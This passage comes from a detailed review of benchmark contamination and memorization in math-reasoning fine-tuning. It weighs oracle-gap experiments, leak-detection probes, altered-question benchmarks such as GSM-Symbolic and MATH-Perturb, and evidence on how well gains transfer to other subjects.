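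| Test and model | Before training | Reinforcement learning, training set | Reinforcement learning, test set | Fine-tuning on teacher's steps, training set | Fine-tuning, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3 billion parameters | 62.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 31.0% | 40.0% |
| MATH, 7 billion | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 64.2% |
| GSM8K, 3 billion | 83.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 64.8% | 68.1% |
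| GSM8K, 7 billion | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |

With reinforcement learning, training on the training set worked almost as well as training on the test set. The OPG was about 1% or less on all four tests, and it stayed below 2% with a Llama model, another training algorithm and three further subjects. With supervised fine-tuning, the OPG was about 5% on GSM8K but 22% to 35% on MATH. For the larger model, the MATH figure was (64.2 − 42.0) / 64.2, or 35%.

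Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping the test questions out of training no longer shows whether a model trained with reinforcement learning can generalize. A simpler explanation is that their training led to little memorization. A model that had memorized the test would score close to 100%, but the best oracle reached only 74.0% on MATH. In reinforcement learning, a model finds out only whether its own attempts were right, so it memorizes answers slowly. A near-zero gap would also be expected if the model had learned a skill that works equally well on new questions of the same kind.

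The starting checkpoints may also have been trained on the test questions, in which case further training would add little. *How Much Is Left Matters* cites a test in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation because training improved their models, but a model can improve for other reasons, such as learning the answer format. The similar results for Llama are better evidence against it, though nobody has shown that Llama's training data was free of these tests.

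The average also hides a gap between seen and new problems at the hardest level. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on MATH problems from level 5, the hardest. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 52.0% to 64.0%, but its accuracy on new level 5 problems rose only from 50.0% to 52.5%. The new set seems to have had about 40 problems per level, so a 2.5-point rise would be one more correct answer. Still, the difference suggests that seeing the exact question matters most where the model would otherwise fail.

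### What this means for training on GSM8K or MATH

Much research on structured fine-tuning trains models on the GSM8K or MATH training set and tests them on the matching test set. This is legitimate as long as the two sets are separate, but the questions in both come from the same source. On GSM8K, a model fine-tuned on the training set with a teacher's steps scored within four points of one fine-tuned on the test itself. A higher GSM8K score after such training is therefore good evidence of skill at GSM8K-style problems, but very little evidence of broader reasoning skill.

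On MATH, the oracle's lead after supervised fine-tuning was 9 points for the smaller model and 22 for the larger one. An undetected leak could therefore account for all of a typical reported gain on MATH, so readers should expect a more careful contamination check there than on GSM8K. Xiong and colleagues' use of the 4,500 MATH test problems outside MATH-500 falls between a leak and ordinary practice, because it let their model train on problems from the same source as the test without giving it the answers.

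Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests how narrow the benefit of training can be. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 2,000 similar mathematics problems, then tested them on five groups of 80 problems, ordered by how closely they resembled the training problems. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. That loss is only two questions and could be chance, but both models' gains shrank steadily as the problems became less similar.

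The fine-tuning results also need careful interpretation because every model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on a training set scored below its starting checkpoint, as PLAN-TUNING's baseline appears to have done. Even fine-tuning on the GSM8K test questions lowered the larger model's score from 88.4% to 79.0%. With batches of 512 examples and five passes through the data, that run updated the parameters only about 15 times, hardly enough to memorize 1,319 answers. On HeadQA, the scores listed for fine-tuning on the test set match those of the models before fine-tuning to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error. The size of the gap under better fine-tuning is unknown.

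### Finding a leak by cutting off the reasoning

Outsiders who can't see the training data have to look for signs of a leak in the model's behaviour. One approach is to give the model the start of a test question and see whether it produces the rest. Another is to compare the probability the model assigns to the test questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. A clearly higher probability for the published order shows that the test file was in the training data. But *Excess Separability* notes that this comparison misses questions that leaked one at a time or were reworded.

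Asking a model to complete test questions can miss a leak in the same way. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each question, generated 16 completions, and measured how closely the best one matched the original. On MATH, the overlap score was 0.62 for the original questions and 0.27 for rewordings. Distillation can also hide a leak. *How Much Is Left Matters* found that two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 completed only 0.2% to 3.4% of MATH-500 questions, although at least one of them started from the Qwen model that could complete more than half. The distilled models may have kept some benefit from the leak while losing the exact wording, but the experiment can't confirm this.

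Lan and colleagues' own method, the Zero-CoT Probe, removes the reasoning trace. A model that can write out its steps will often solve a question whether or not it has seen that question before, which hides any memorization. Without written steps, the model has to calculate the answer internally or remember it.

First, the tester makes the model answer immediately. With an open model, the tester starts the response with an opened answer box, and with a closed one, the prompt forbids any explanation. Next, one model writes a new version of each question with different wording and numbers but the same logic, and two other models check it. In one example, 6 books form a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so the books average 160 pages. The new version has 5 notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, so the average is 270. Finally, the tester compares the model's accuracy on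 the original and new questions, because a model that has memorized "160" loses its advantage when the numbers change.

Lan and colleagues tried this on two mathematics models whose developers had openly trained on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. They treated those training questions as a leaked test, then reworded them but kept the numbers to imitate a disguised leak. For a clean comparison, they used GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems published after both models' training data ended.

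| Model and questions, no trace | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH (trained on) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH (trained on) | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K (trained on) | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM1K (clean) | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM1K (clean) | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

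Rewording the questions the models had trained on removed only part of their advantage, while changing the numbers removed much more. When Qwen could write out its steps, it scored 95.8% on the original GSM8K questions and 96.2% on those with new numbers, so the leak did not show in these scores.

To summarize the evidence, Lan and colleagues convert the *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no leak, into a "contamination confidence" *C*:

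$$B = \frac{1}{-e\,p \ln p}, \qquad C = \frac{B}{B + 1}$$

This applies when *p* is below about 0.37, and otherwise *C* is 0.5. A *p*-value of 0.05 gives a *C* of 0.71, and 0.01 gives 0.89. These values are upper limits on the probability of a leak, assuming a leak and no leak were equally likely to begin with.

Lan and colleagues give no false-positive or false-negative rates, but their experiments allow a rough count. The accuracy-based confidence was always about 0.88 or higher in the nine combinations where a model had trained on the questions, and never exceeded 0.57 in the four where it had not. The lack of false alarms in those four cases is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flagged half of all clean tests would still raise no false alarms in four cases 6% of the time.

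The new questions could also be harder to answer without steps, which would look like a leak. Human raters judged 93 of 100 GSM8K pairs and 94 of 100 MATH pairs to be equally difficult. The equal scores with full traces are weaker evidence, since slightly harder arithmetic would barely lower the score of a model that gets 96% right. The best evidence against this explanation comes from GSM1K, where the same procedure caused no clear drop in accuracy.

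In the most relevant experiment for fine-tuning, Lan and colleagues deliberately leaked 2,172 competition problems to Qwen2.5-Math by fine-tuning it on six rewordings of each, followed by reinforcement learning. They kept another 2,172 problems as a control. Accuracy rose on the leaked half and stayed about the same on the control half. Without a reasoning trace, the model solved 26.7% of the leaked problems in their original wording and 16.7% of the versions with new numbers, in a sample of 1,000. Confidence in detecting the leak was 1.00 with this sample, but only 0.89 with 200 questions and 0.58 with 50. Testers would therefore learn little from accuracy alone about a leak of one year's AIME. For open models, they can instead measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which gave a confidence of 0.87 to 0.95 with 50 questions.

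Lan and colleagues also checked publicly available Qwen and GPT models for leaks of the GSM8K test set and MATH-500. A Qwen3 model showed no sign of a leak on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the confidence that the test had leaked was 0.72 based on accuracy but above 0.99 based on probabilities. PLAN-TUNING fine-tuned a Qwen3 model and apparently tested it on MATH-500, so that model may already have been trained on some of the questions before fine-tuning. The method can't show when a leak happened, but running it before and after fine-tuning would show whether the fine-tuning data had added to the leak.

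### Leaks that return after clean fine-tuning

A leak from pretraining can seem to disappear and then come back. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. They trained each model twice, once on clean data and once with five copies of the GSM8K test and a programming test, MBPP, mixed into the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained both versions further, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, on the tests' official training sets, which contained no leaked questions.

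The contaminated models scored much higher just after seeing the test questions, but their lead was close to zero by the end of pretraining. The lead returned after either kind of further training. It was more than 2 points in every case except the smallest Qwen model after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and about 4 points at most.

After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an extra advantage on the leaked tests but none on GSM-Plus, an altered version of GSM8K. This suggests that the fine-tuning brought back memorized material. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage on GSM-Plus, though a smaller one than on the leaked tests, so some of what they learned from the leaked questions seems to have helped more generally. In larger models, the advantage limited to the leaked tests was greater after supervised fine-tuning but smaller after reinforcement learning.

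These differences are small. If both versions of a model score about 50% on GSM8K, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 3.8 points by Kocyigit and Yildirim's method, and that margin leaves out variation between training runs. No single gap of 2 to 4 points is convincing, although the pattern repeats across models and on both mathematics and programming. The effect could be larger in other settings, because the leak was mild and came early, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

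Even if the fine-tuning examples contain no test questions, contamination is therefore still possible. Structured fine-tuning could raise a model's score a few points above its starting checkpoint by helping it recall test questions it saw in pretraining, and the checkpoint's score would not reveal this. Comparing structured with ordinary fine-tuning from the same checkpoint reduces the problem, since both can help the model recall the same questions. It doesn't remove the problem, because one answer format may resemble the leaked text more closely and so help the model recall more of it.

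## Testing on altered and newly written questions

Researchers can also check for memorized answers by writing new questions of the same kind, changing the names and numbers in old ones, or editing an old question so that its usual solution no longer works. What a lower score means depends on the kind of change, and sometimes it only means that the new questions are harder.

### One question in three forms

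In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered some of the hardest problems in MATH. The first and last rows below paraphrase one of their pairs, and the middle row is an added example of a lighter change.

| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ten people sit at a round table, and a host picks three at random to give a talk. How likely is it that the three sit side by side? | 1/12 |
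| Lightly changed | The same question with twelve people | 3/55 |
| Method-breaking | Ten people sit at a round table, and a host picks three at random to speak in a set order. How likely is it that the first speaker sits next to the second, and the second next to the third? | 1/36 |

Ten people form 120 possible groups of three, and in 10 of these the three sit side by side, so the probability is 1/12. With twelve people, the same method gives 12 out of 220. In the last question the order of the speakers matters, so counting groups isn't enough. Of the 720 ordered picks, 20 work, because the second speaker can be any of the ten and the two neighbours can speak in either order.

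A model that has memorized the answer "1/12" fails the lightly changed question, while one that has learned to count groups passes it but may still fail the method-breaking question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the method-breaking question in 10 of 20 attempts. In 3 of the 10 failures, it ignored the order and answered 1/12.

### New questions of the same kind

GSM1K consists of 1,205 grade-school math problems that people wrote for the company Scale AI to resemble GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. If a model scores lower on GSM1K than on GSM8K, it probably had some advantage on the older questions. Those questions may have leaked into its training data, but Zhang and colleagues also point out that developers may collect training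 data that resembles a test, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it.

This reasoning works only if the two sets are equally difficult. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Only 1,419 of the 2,108 problems passed. The researchers later removed more problems so that the remaining answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

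They also tested how well the two sets match, using people who had not written any of the problems. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1K problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.4 from GSM1K and 4.1 from GSM8K. This second test is a rough check of speed on a few problems, but it gives no sign that GSM1K is harder.

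The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on GSM1K than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1K at almost every size, while the leading models of mid-2024 did about equally well on both sets. This also helps to rule out the possibility that GSM1K is harder, since a harder set should have lowered the leading models' scores too, unless the questions were too easy for them. Even the models that dropped had real skill, as Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

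Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1K by June 2025 at the latest, so models trained since then may have had its questions in their training data.

### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. A program filled in each template 50 times, which produced 50 tests of 100 questions each. The paper also includes harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a version with a statement that looks relevant but isn't.

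In one question with such a distraction, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
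| Gemma2-9B-IT | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Many small models scored several points lower when the researchers changed the names and numbers in the questions, but GPT-4o scored almost the same. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did.

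Mirzadeh and colleagues say these results support their view that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. The results with extra conditions are weak evidence for this, because extra conditions make a question harder for anyone. Even changing the numbers may have added some difficulty, since more of the answers have three digits. Gemma2-9B-IT calculated 98.9% of its equations correctly on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. Over four calculations, that difference would account for about 2 points of the 7.9-point drop in accuracy.

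Mirzadeh and colleagues recount that Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that the analysis treated the score on the original questions as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's original score has a standard error of 3.2 points, so its drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. The variation between the 50 tests also seems to be no more than luck would produce. If the model had an 82.1% chance of solving each question, the expected standard deviation would be 3.8 points, and the measured one was 3.4.

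Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions. They reply that a model that truly understood a question would solve every version of it, so any variation in its performance reveals a weakness. This is a fair standard for a perfect reasoner, but a fine-tuned model can fall short of it and still have improved. The more useful measure is therefore how much of the model's gain remains when the numbers in the questions change.

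### Changes that break the method

For MATH-Perturb, twelve PhD students wrote two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still worked after the light change but not after the method-breaking one. Both changes had to be small and had to alter the answer. A second student checked each answer, and the researchers reviewed every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the students'.

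| Model | Original | Lightly changed | Method-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B, problems from the MATH training set | 32.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| MetaMath-13B, problems from the MATH test set | 5.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |

The scores of MetaMath-13B, which other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematics, show the effect of memorizing training problems. The model solved 53 of the 164 problems that came from the MATH training set, but only 12 of the lightly changed versions. On the 115 problems from the test set, it solved 6 originals and 9 lightly changed versions. Its accuracy on new problems of this level was therefore about 5% to 8%, well below its 32% on the original training problems.

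For o1-mini, light changes made no difference to the score, and method-breaking changes lowered it by 16 points. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this drop to models applying familiar techniques without checking whether they still fit. They also describe the method-breaking problems as harder, and the scores don't show how much each cause contributed. The drop was 15 points for problems from the MATH training set and 17 for those from the test set, so memorized training problems can't explain it unless the test problems had leaked as well.

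Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorization. One original problem asked for all integers that satisfy an equation, and the altered version asked for the smallest. In some attempts, o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both as its answer. The researchers count this as memorizing what the original asked for, but a person in a hurry could make the same mistake by overlooking the changed word.

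Another of their experiments better separates habit from difficulty. They added the original problem and its solution to the prompt, then asked the method-breaking question. The large commercial models solved 24% to 40% of the problems they had failed before, but also failed some they had solved. For most models, the net gain was less than 5%. The questions were no harder than before, so the new failures suggest that the old solution misled the models, although some may be due to chance.

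### Results for models from 2026

All of those scores are for models that have since been replaced. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost only 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions when it wrote out its steps. Letting it write and run programs did not make it more robust.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses harder questions, changing how problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME are presented in 13 different ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and Nemotron-7B. Claude 4.6 Opus also dropped by 52%, but mostly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Refusals earn no points, but they reveal little about whether the model could have solved the problems.

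Strong models can also do worse when only a test's inputs change. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 was right 99.1% of the time on inputs from a public test, but its accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on new inputs to the same programs. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs than on the public ones, so the new inputs can't have been much harder in general. GPT-5.2 may have seen the public test in training, though the scores alone don't prove it.

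Typing errors can also lower scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's score in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the leading models tested. This result helps in judging reliability, but misspelling a question tests something different from changing the problem.

Most studies of structured fine-tuning use small open models. The older results remain a reasonable guide for these models, and the large drops in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* suggest that testing on altered questions is still necessary.

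### Allowing for harder or faulty questions

Some altered questions are unclear. One GSM-Symbolic question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer, $60, ignores the donation. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong on a strict reading, but many people would assume the "if" condition was there for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people's answers to such simple questions vary very little, but they give no human scores.

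Some altered questions have the wrong reference answer. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, used altered questions from an earlier dataset, ReasonAgain, and found that the reference answers were wrong for about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore appear to lose about 8 points on GSM8K and 17 on MATH.

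On MATH, three large models solved more than 99% of the original questions but only 68% to 72% of the variants. Because all three fell from near-perfect scores to about the same level, faults in the variants may explain part of the drop. However, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues report that removing the faulty questions changed the drops only modestly.

Researchers can control for difficulty in several ways. They can have people solve both sets of questions, as Zhang and colleagues did, preferably with enough people and time to measure accuracy as well as speed. They can test models that finished training before the original questions appeared. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B and found little difference between the sets, but models of that period solved so few problems that a difference would have been hard to detect. Researchers can also use a program to generate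 variants that have as many steps as the originals and use numbers of similar size.

For a claim about fine-tuning, the best control is the starting checkpoint. Let *O* be accuracy on the original questions and *V* accuracy on the variants, both measured before and after training. The comparison is

$$D = (V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}})$$

If training raises the score on the originals by 10 points and the score on the variants by 4, *D* is −6, and 6 of those 10 points depend on the original questions. A *D* near zero means that the gain carries over to the variants. Harder or faulty variants lower *V* both before and after training, so most of their effect on *D* cancels out. Less of it cancels when a score is close to 0% or 100%, because the score then has little room to change.

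### Training on solutions written as programs

Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University, tested whether a more rigid solution format would make models robust. They fine-tuned two small models on GSM8K solutions written as Python programs. One version of the training problems kept the names and numbers, while the other replaced them with labelled variables, so "Alice has 5 books" would become a statement about a variable for Alice's books. The models then wrote programs to answer 1,121 original GSM8K questions and 6,701 variants with new numbers, and a computer ran the programs.

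| Model and training | Originals | Variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 83.6% | 69.2% | 14.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training with variables | 88.2% | 74.6% | 13.7 points |
| Mistral-7B, before | 58.2% | 49.6% | 8.5 points |
| Mistral-7B, after training with variables | 60.9% | 53.7% | 7.2 points |

Training with the original names and numbers gave almost identical results. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues stress that the drop barely shrank, and conclude that models learn solution templates rather than the underlying mathematics.

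The gains in their table are encouraging, though. Llama gained 4.6 points on the originals and 5.4 on the variants, so *D* is +0.8. For Mistral, *D* is +1.3. The training helped at least as much on new numbers as on old ones, as we would expect if it taught a useful skill. Most of the drop on the variants was there before training, so it is weak evidence about what the training taught.

The models also became more consistent. Before training, Llama solved the original but failed at least one variant for 431 problems, and training reduced this number to 212. The number can fall without much change in the average drop. Suppose a model fails one variant of each of three problems before training, and three variants of a single problem afterward. The number of failures is the same, but they fall on fewer problems. Llama also became more consistent in some cases by failing every version of a problem.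 The number of problems for which it failed the original and all the variants rose from 20 to 48.

Many of the errors came from a failure to round. A program might calculate that a class needs 3.5 boxes when the answer has to be 4. When the researchers rounded such answers automatically, the trained Llama's score on the variants rose from 74.6% to 83.1%. Giving whole numbers of people or boxes is part of solving the problem, but failing to do so is a much narrower mistake than being unable to reason.

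The training mainly made the models better at writing short programs for grade-school problems. When the trained models solved GSM8K problems in ordinary sentences, they showed no systematic improvement, and their accuracy on MATH fell slightly.

### Memorization and generalization together

Fine-tuning can increase memorization and improve performance on new problems at the same time. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights, then Ann must be a knight and Ben a knave. If Ben says instead that at least one of them is a knave, then Ann must be a knave and Ben a knight.

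These puzzles avoid several problems with altered mathematics questions. A program writes each puzzle, alters it by replacing a statement or part of one, and calculates the new answer. The alteration doesn't change the number of people or the complexity of their statements. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so a particular one is very unlikely to be in a model's training data by accident.

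Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of one size, with or without worked steps. They then altered the training puzzles and calculated

$$\text{memorization score} = \frac{\text{puzzles solved} - \text{puzzles solved in both forms}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

For eight-person puzzles, the score reached about 50%. The models had learned to solve many of the training puzzles but got them wrong when one statement changed.

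Accuracy also rose on new puzzles, usually even when they had a different number of people than those in training. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 of them with only the answers, it solved 52% of new ones. With this much data, adding worked steps generally raised accuracy further. Worked solutions that each contained one wrong step also helped, though less than correct ones did.

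The memorization score can rise even as a model gets better at handling altered puzzles, because it also depends on how many original puzzles the model solves. For example, a model that solves 20 of 100 puzzles early in training and fails 16 of those after a change scores 16%. If it later solves 90 and fails 45 of those after a change, it scores 45%. The score has nearly tripled, even though the share of solved puzzles that the model can still solve after a change has risen from a fifth to a half. Xie and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's score rose during training while the share of solved puzzles it failed after a change fell.

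The generalization did not extend to puzzles with swapped roles, in which knights lied and knaves told the truth. Accuracy on these was close to zero. The models had apparently learned to reason with the usual rule but not to check which rule applied.

Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 GSM-Symbolic questions with one extra condition. The model improved slightly on new questions of that kind but got worse on questions with two extra conditions. The researchers conclude that more training data will not improve reasoning. That is a lot to infer from one model and one dataset, especially since training on smaller logic puzzles often helped with larger ones.

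### Training on rules instead of solutions

In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to link keywords with solution steps. In one of their tests, models tended to apply Pythagoras's theorem when a question mentioned a "right angle", even if the triangle wasn't right-angled. Their method, Theorem-SFT, trains a model on descriptions of about 6,400 rules taken from the MATH training set. Each description covers when the rule applies, which parts of a problem it refers to, and how to use it. Further examples show how to combine two to five rules.

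| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Theorem-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM1K | 56.3% | 39.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM1K | 73.9% | 64.2% | 76.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM1K | 39.9% | 26.7% | 41.4% |

Unlike PLAN-TUNING, this study includes the starting checkpoints. Theorem-SFT beat them by 5 to 14 points on MATH-500. On GSM1K, whose questions are newly written, it beat them by only 1 to 2 points, which could be chance, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by 10 to 17 points. Most of Theorem-SFT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning on GSM1K therefore comes from the drop that ordinary fine-tuning caused. Peng and colleagues describe GSM1K as a test of basic arithmetic, where theorems matter less, so they would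 expect a small gain there. MATH-Perturb would test their claim better, because its method-breaking questions check whether a model still applies a familiar rule when it no longer works.

The rule descriptions include counterexamples and other explanations that ordinary solutions lack, so the two kinds of training differ in content as well as structure, although Peng and colleagues say that both draw on the same knowledge.

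One of the printed solutions also raises doubts about how the model reached its answer. The problem is to solve (*x* − 3)³ + (*x* − 7)³ = (2*x* − 10)³. The model expands the right-hand side incorrectly and arrives at an equation containing 226*x* instead of 426*x*. A few lines later, it writes the factors of the correct equation and gives the right roots, 3, 5 and 7. Those roots don't follow from the steps it wrote, so it may have remembered them or found them in some other way.

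### Base models and instruction-tuned models

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have only gone through pretraining, with versions trained to follow instructions. They counted a question as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was correct. Instruction-tuned models did much worse on the method-breaking questions than on MATH-500. Kimi-K2's score fell from 94.2% to 76.3%, and Llama3-70B's from 59.8% to 22.2%. They take this as a sign that the gains from instruction tuning are brittle.

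The comparison can't support that conclusion because it includes no scores for base models on the altered questions, and those models might have dropped just as much. MATH-500 is also a poor match for the altered questions, since it covers all five levels of difficulty and they come only from the hardest. The measured drop also depended heavily on the marking program. Qwen3-14B fell by 38 points with one program and 16 with another.

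The study's other main finding is that base models often did better on GSM8K than instruction-tuned models when the prompt contained no worked examples. Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of the questions as a base model and 58.2% after instruction tuning. But the two groups generated their answers differently. Each base model started its 20 answers with different tokens, which produced varied solutions. The instruction-tuned models ran at a temperature of 0.05, so their 20 answers were probably almost the same, and those answers had to follow a strict data format. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the difference for Llama3-70B shrank from 33 points to 4. The study is therefore better evidence of how prompts and sampling affect scores than of how instruction tuning affects reasoning.

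### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. In 2026, leading AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and proof-checking programs have confirmed some of the solutions. The systems may still have built their proofs from published methods.

These successes show what the most capable systems can do, but not how much structured fine-tuning contributed, because such systems combine many kinds of training. A list of solved problems also gives no success rate unless the researchers report the failures. The small models in most fine-tuning studies would probably solve none of these problems before or after training, so new or altered questions are much more informative for them.

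## Testing transfer to other subjects

New and altered mathematics questions still test only mathematics, but a model that has become better at reasoning in general should also improve on subjects its training never covered. Suppose a model trains only on mathematics and learns to work out which quantities it needs, find them one at a time and check the result. The same habits should help it predict what a program will do, rule out options in a physics question or apply a chain of logical rules. A gain on these tasks can't come from memorized mathematics answers.

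A failure to improve is harder to interpret. The model may lack the necessary facts or give unreadable answers, but training may also have stopped too early, or the model may have gained a skill while losing some knowledge. Transfer can fail even within mathematics. Parmar and colleagues, for example, saw no clear benefit from mixing GSM8K with MATH.

### The claim that supervised fine-tuning memorizes

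In 2025, Chu and colleagues concluded that models memorize under supervised fine-tuning and generalize under reinforcement learning, and many later researchers started from this conclusion. But Chu and colleagues used synthetic tasks and trained their models without long reasoning traces, as Ren, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. Chu's result is therefore weak evidence about the now common practice of training on long traces.

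*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same pattern in realistic problems. It compares more than 20 published reasoning models with their starting checkpoints on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and science, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. Gains consistently transferred more in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained with supervised fine-tuning. But the models also differed in size, training data and starting checkpoint, so this survey can't show that the training method caused the difference.

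Huan and colleagues then trained three copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They used supervised fine-tuning for two copies, training one on long traces and the other on short answers, all taken from correct solutions by a larger Qwen model. They trained the third with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before training | Supervised, long traces | Supervised, short answers | Reinforcement learning |
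|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 40.7% |

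Long traces and reinforcement learning raised the mathematics average by similar amounts, 22 and 26 points. On the four tasks that need little reasoning, the average fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with long traces and rose to 53.2% with reinforcement learning.

To summarize transfer in one number, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}} \times 100$$

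For the other reasoning tests, they report an index of 69 for long traces and 80 for reinforcement learning. Applying the formula to their printed scores gives 86 and 84, which would reverse the order. Both indices depend almost entirely on ACPBench, where all three trained models had relative gains of more than 500%. Without that test, the index is about −1 for long traces and 15 for reinforcement learning. The model trained on short answers has an index of 742 because it barely improved at mathematics and the formula divides by that improvement. The individual scores are a better guide, and they favour reinforcement learning on programming and medicine.

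The HaluEval questions call for a yes or a no, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3% probably means that the model rarely gave an answer the marking program could read. That is a fault for anyone who needs a yes or a no, but it doesn't show that the model had become worse at spotting false statements.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

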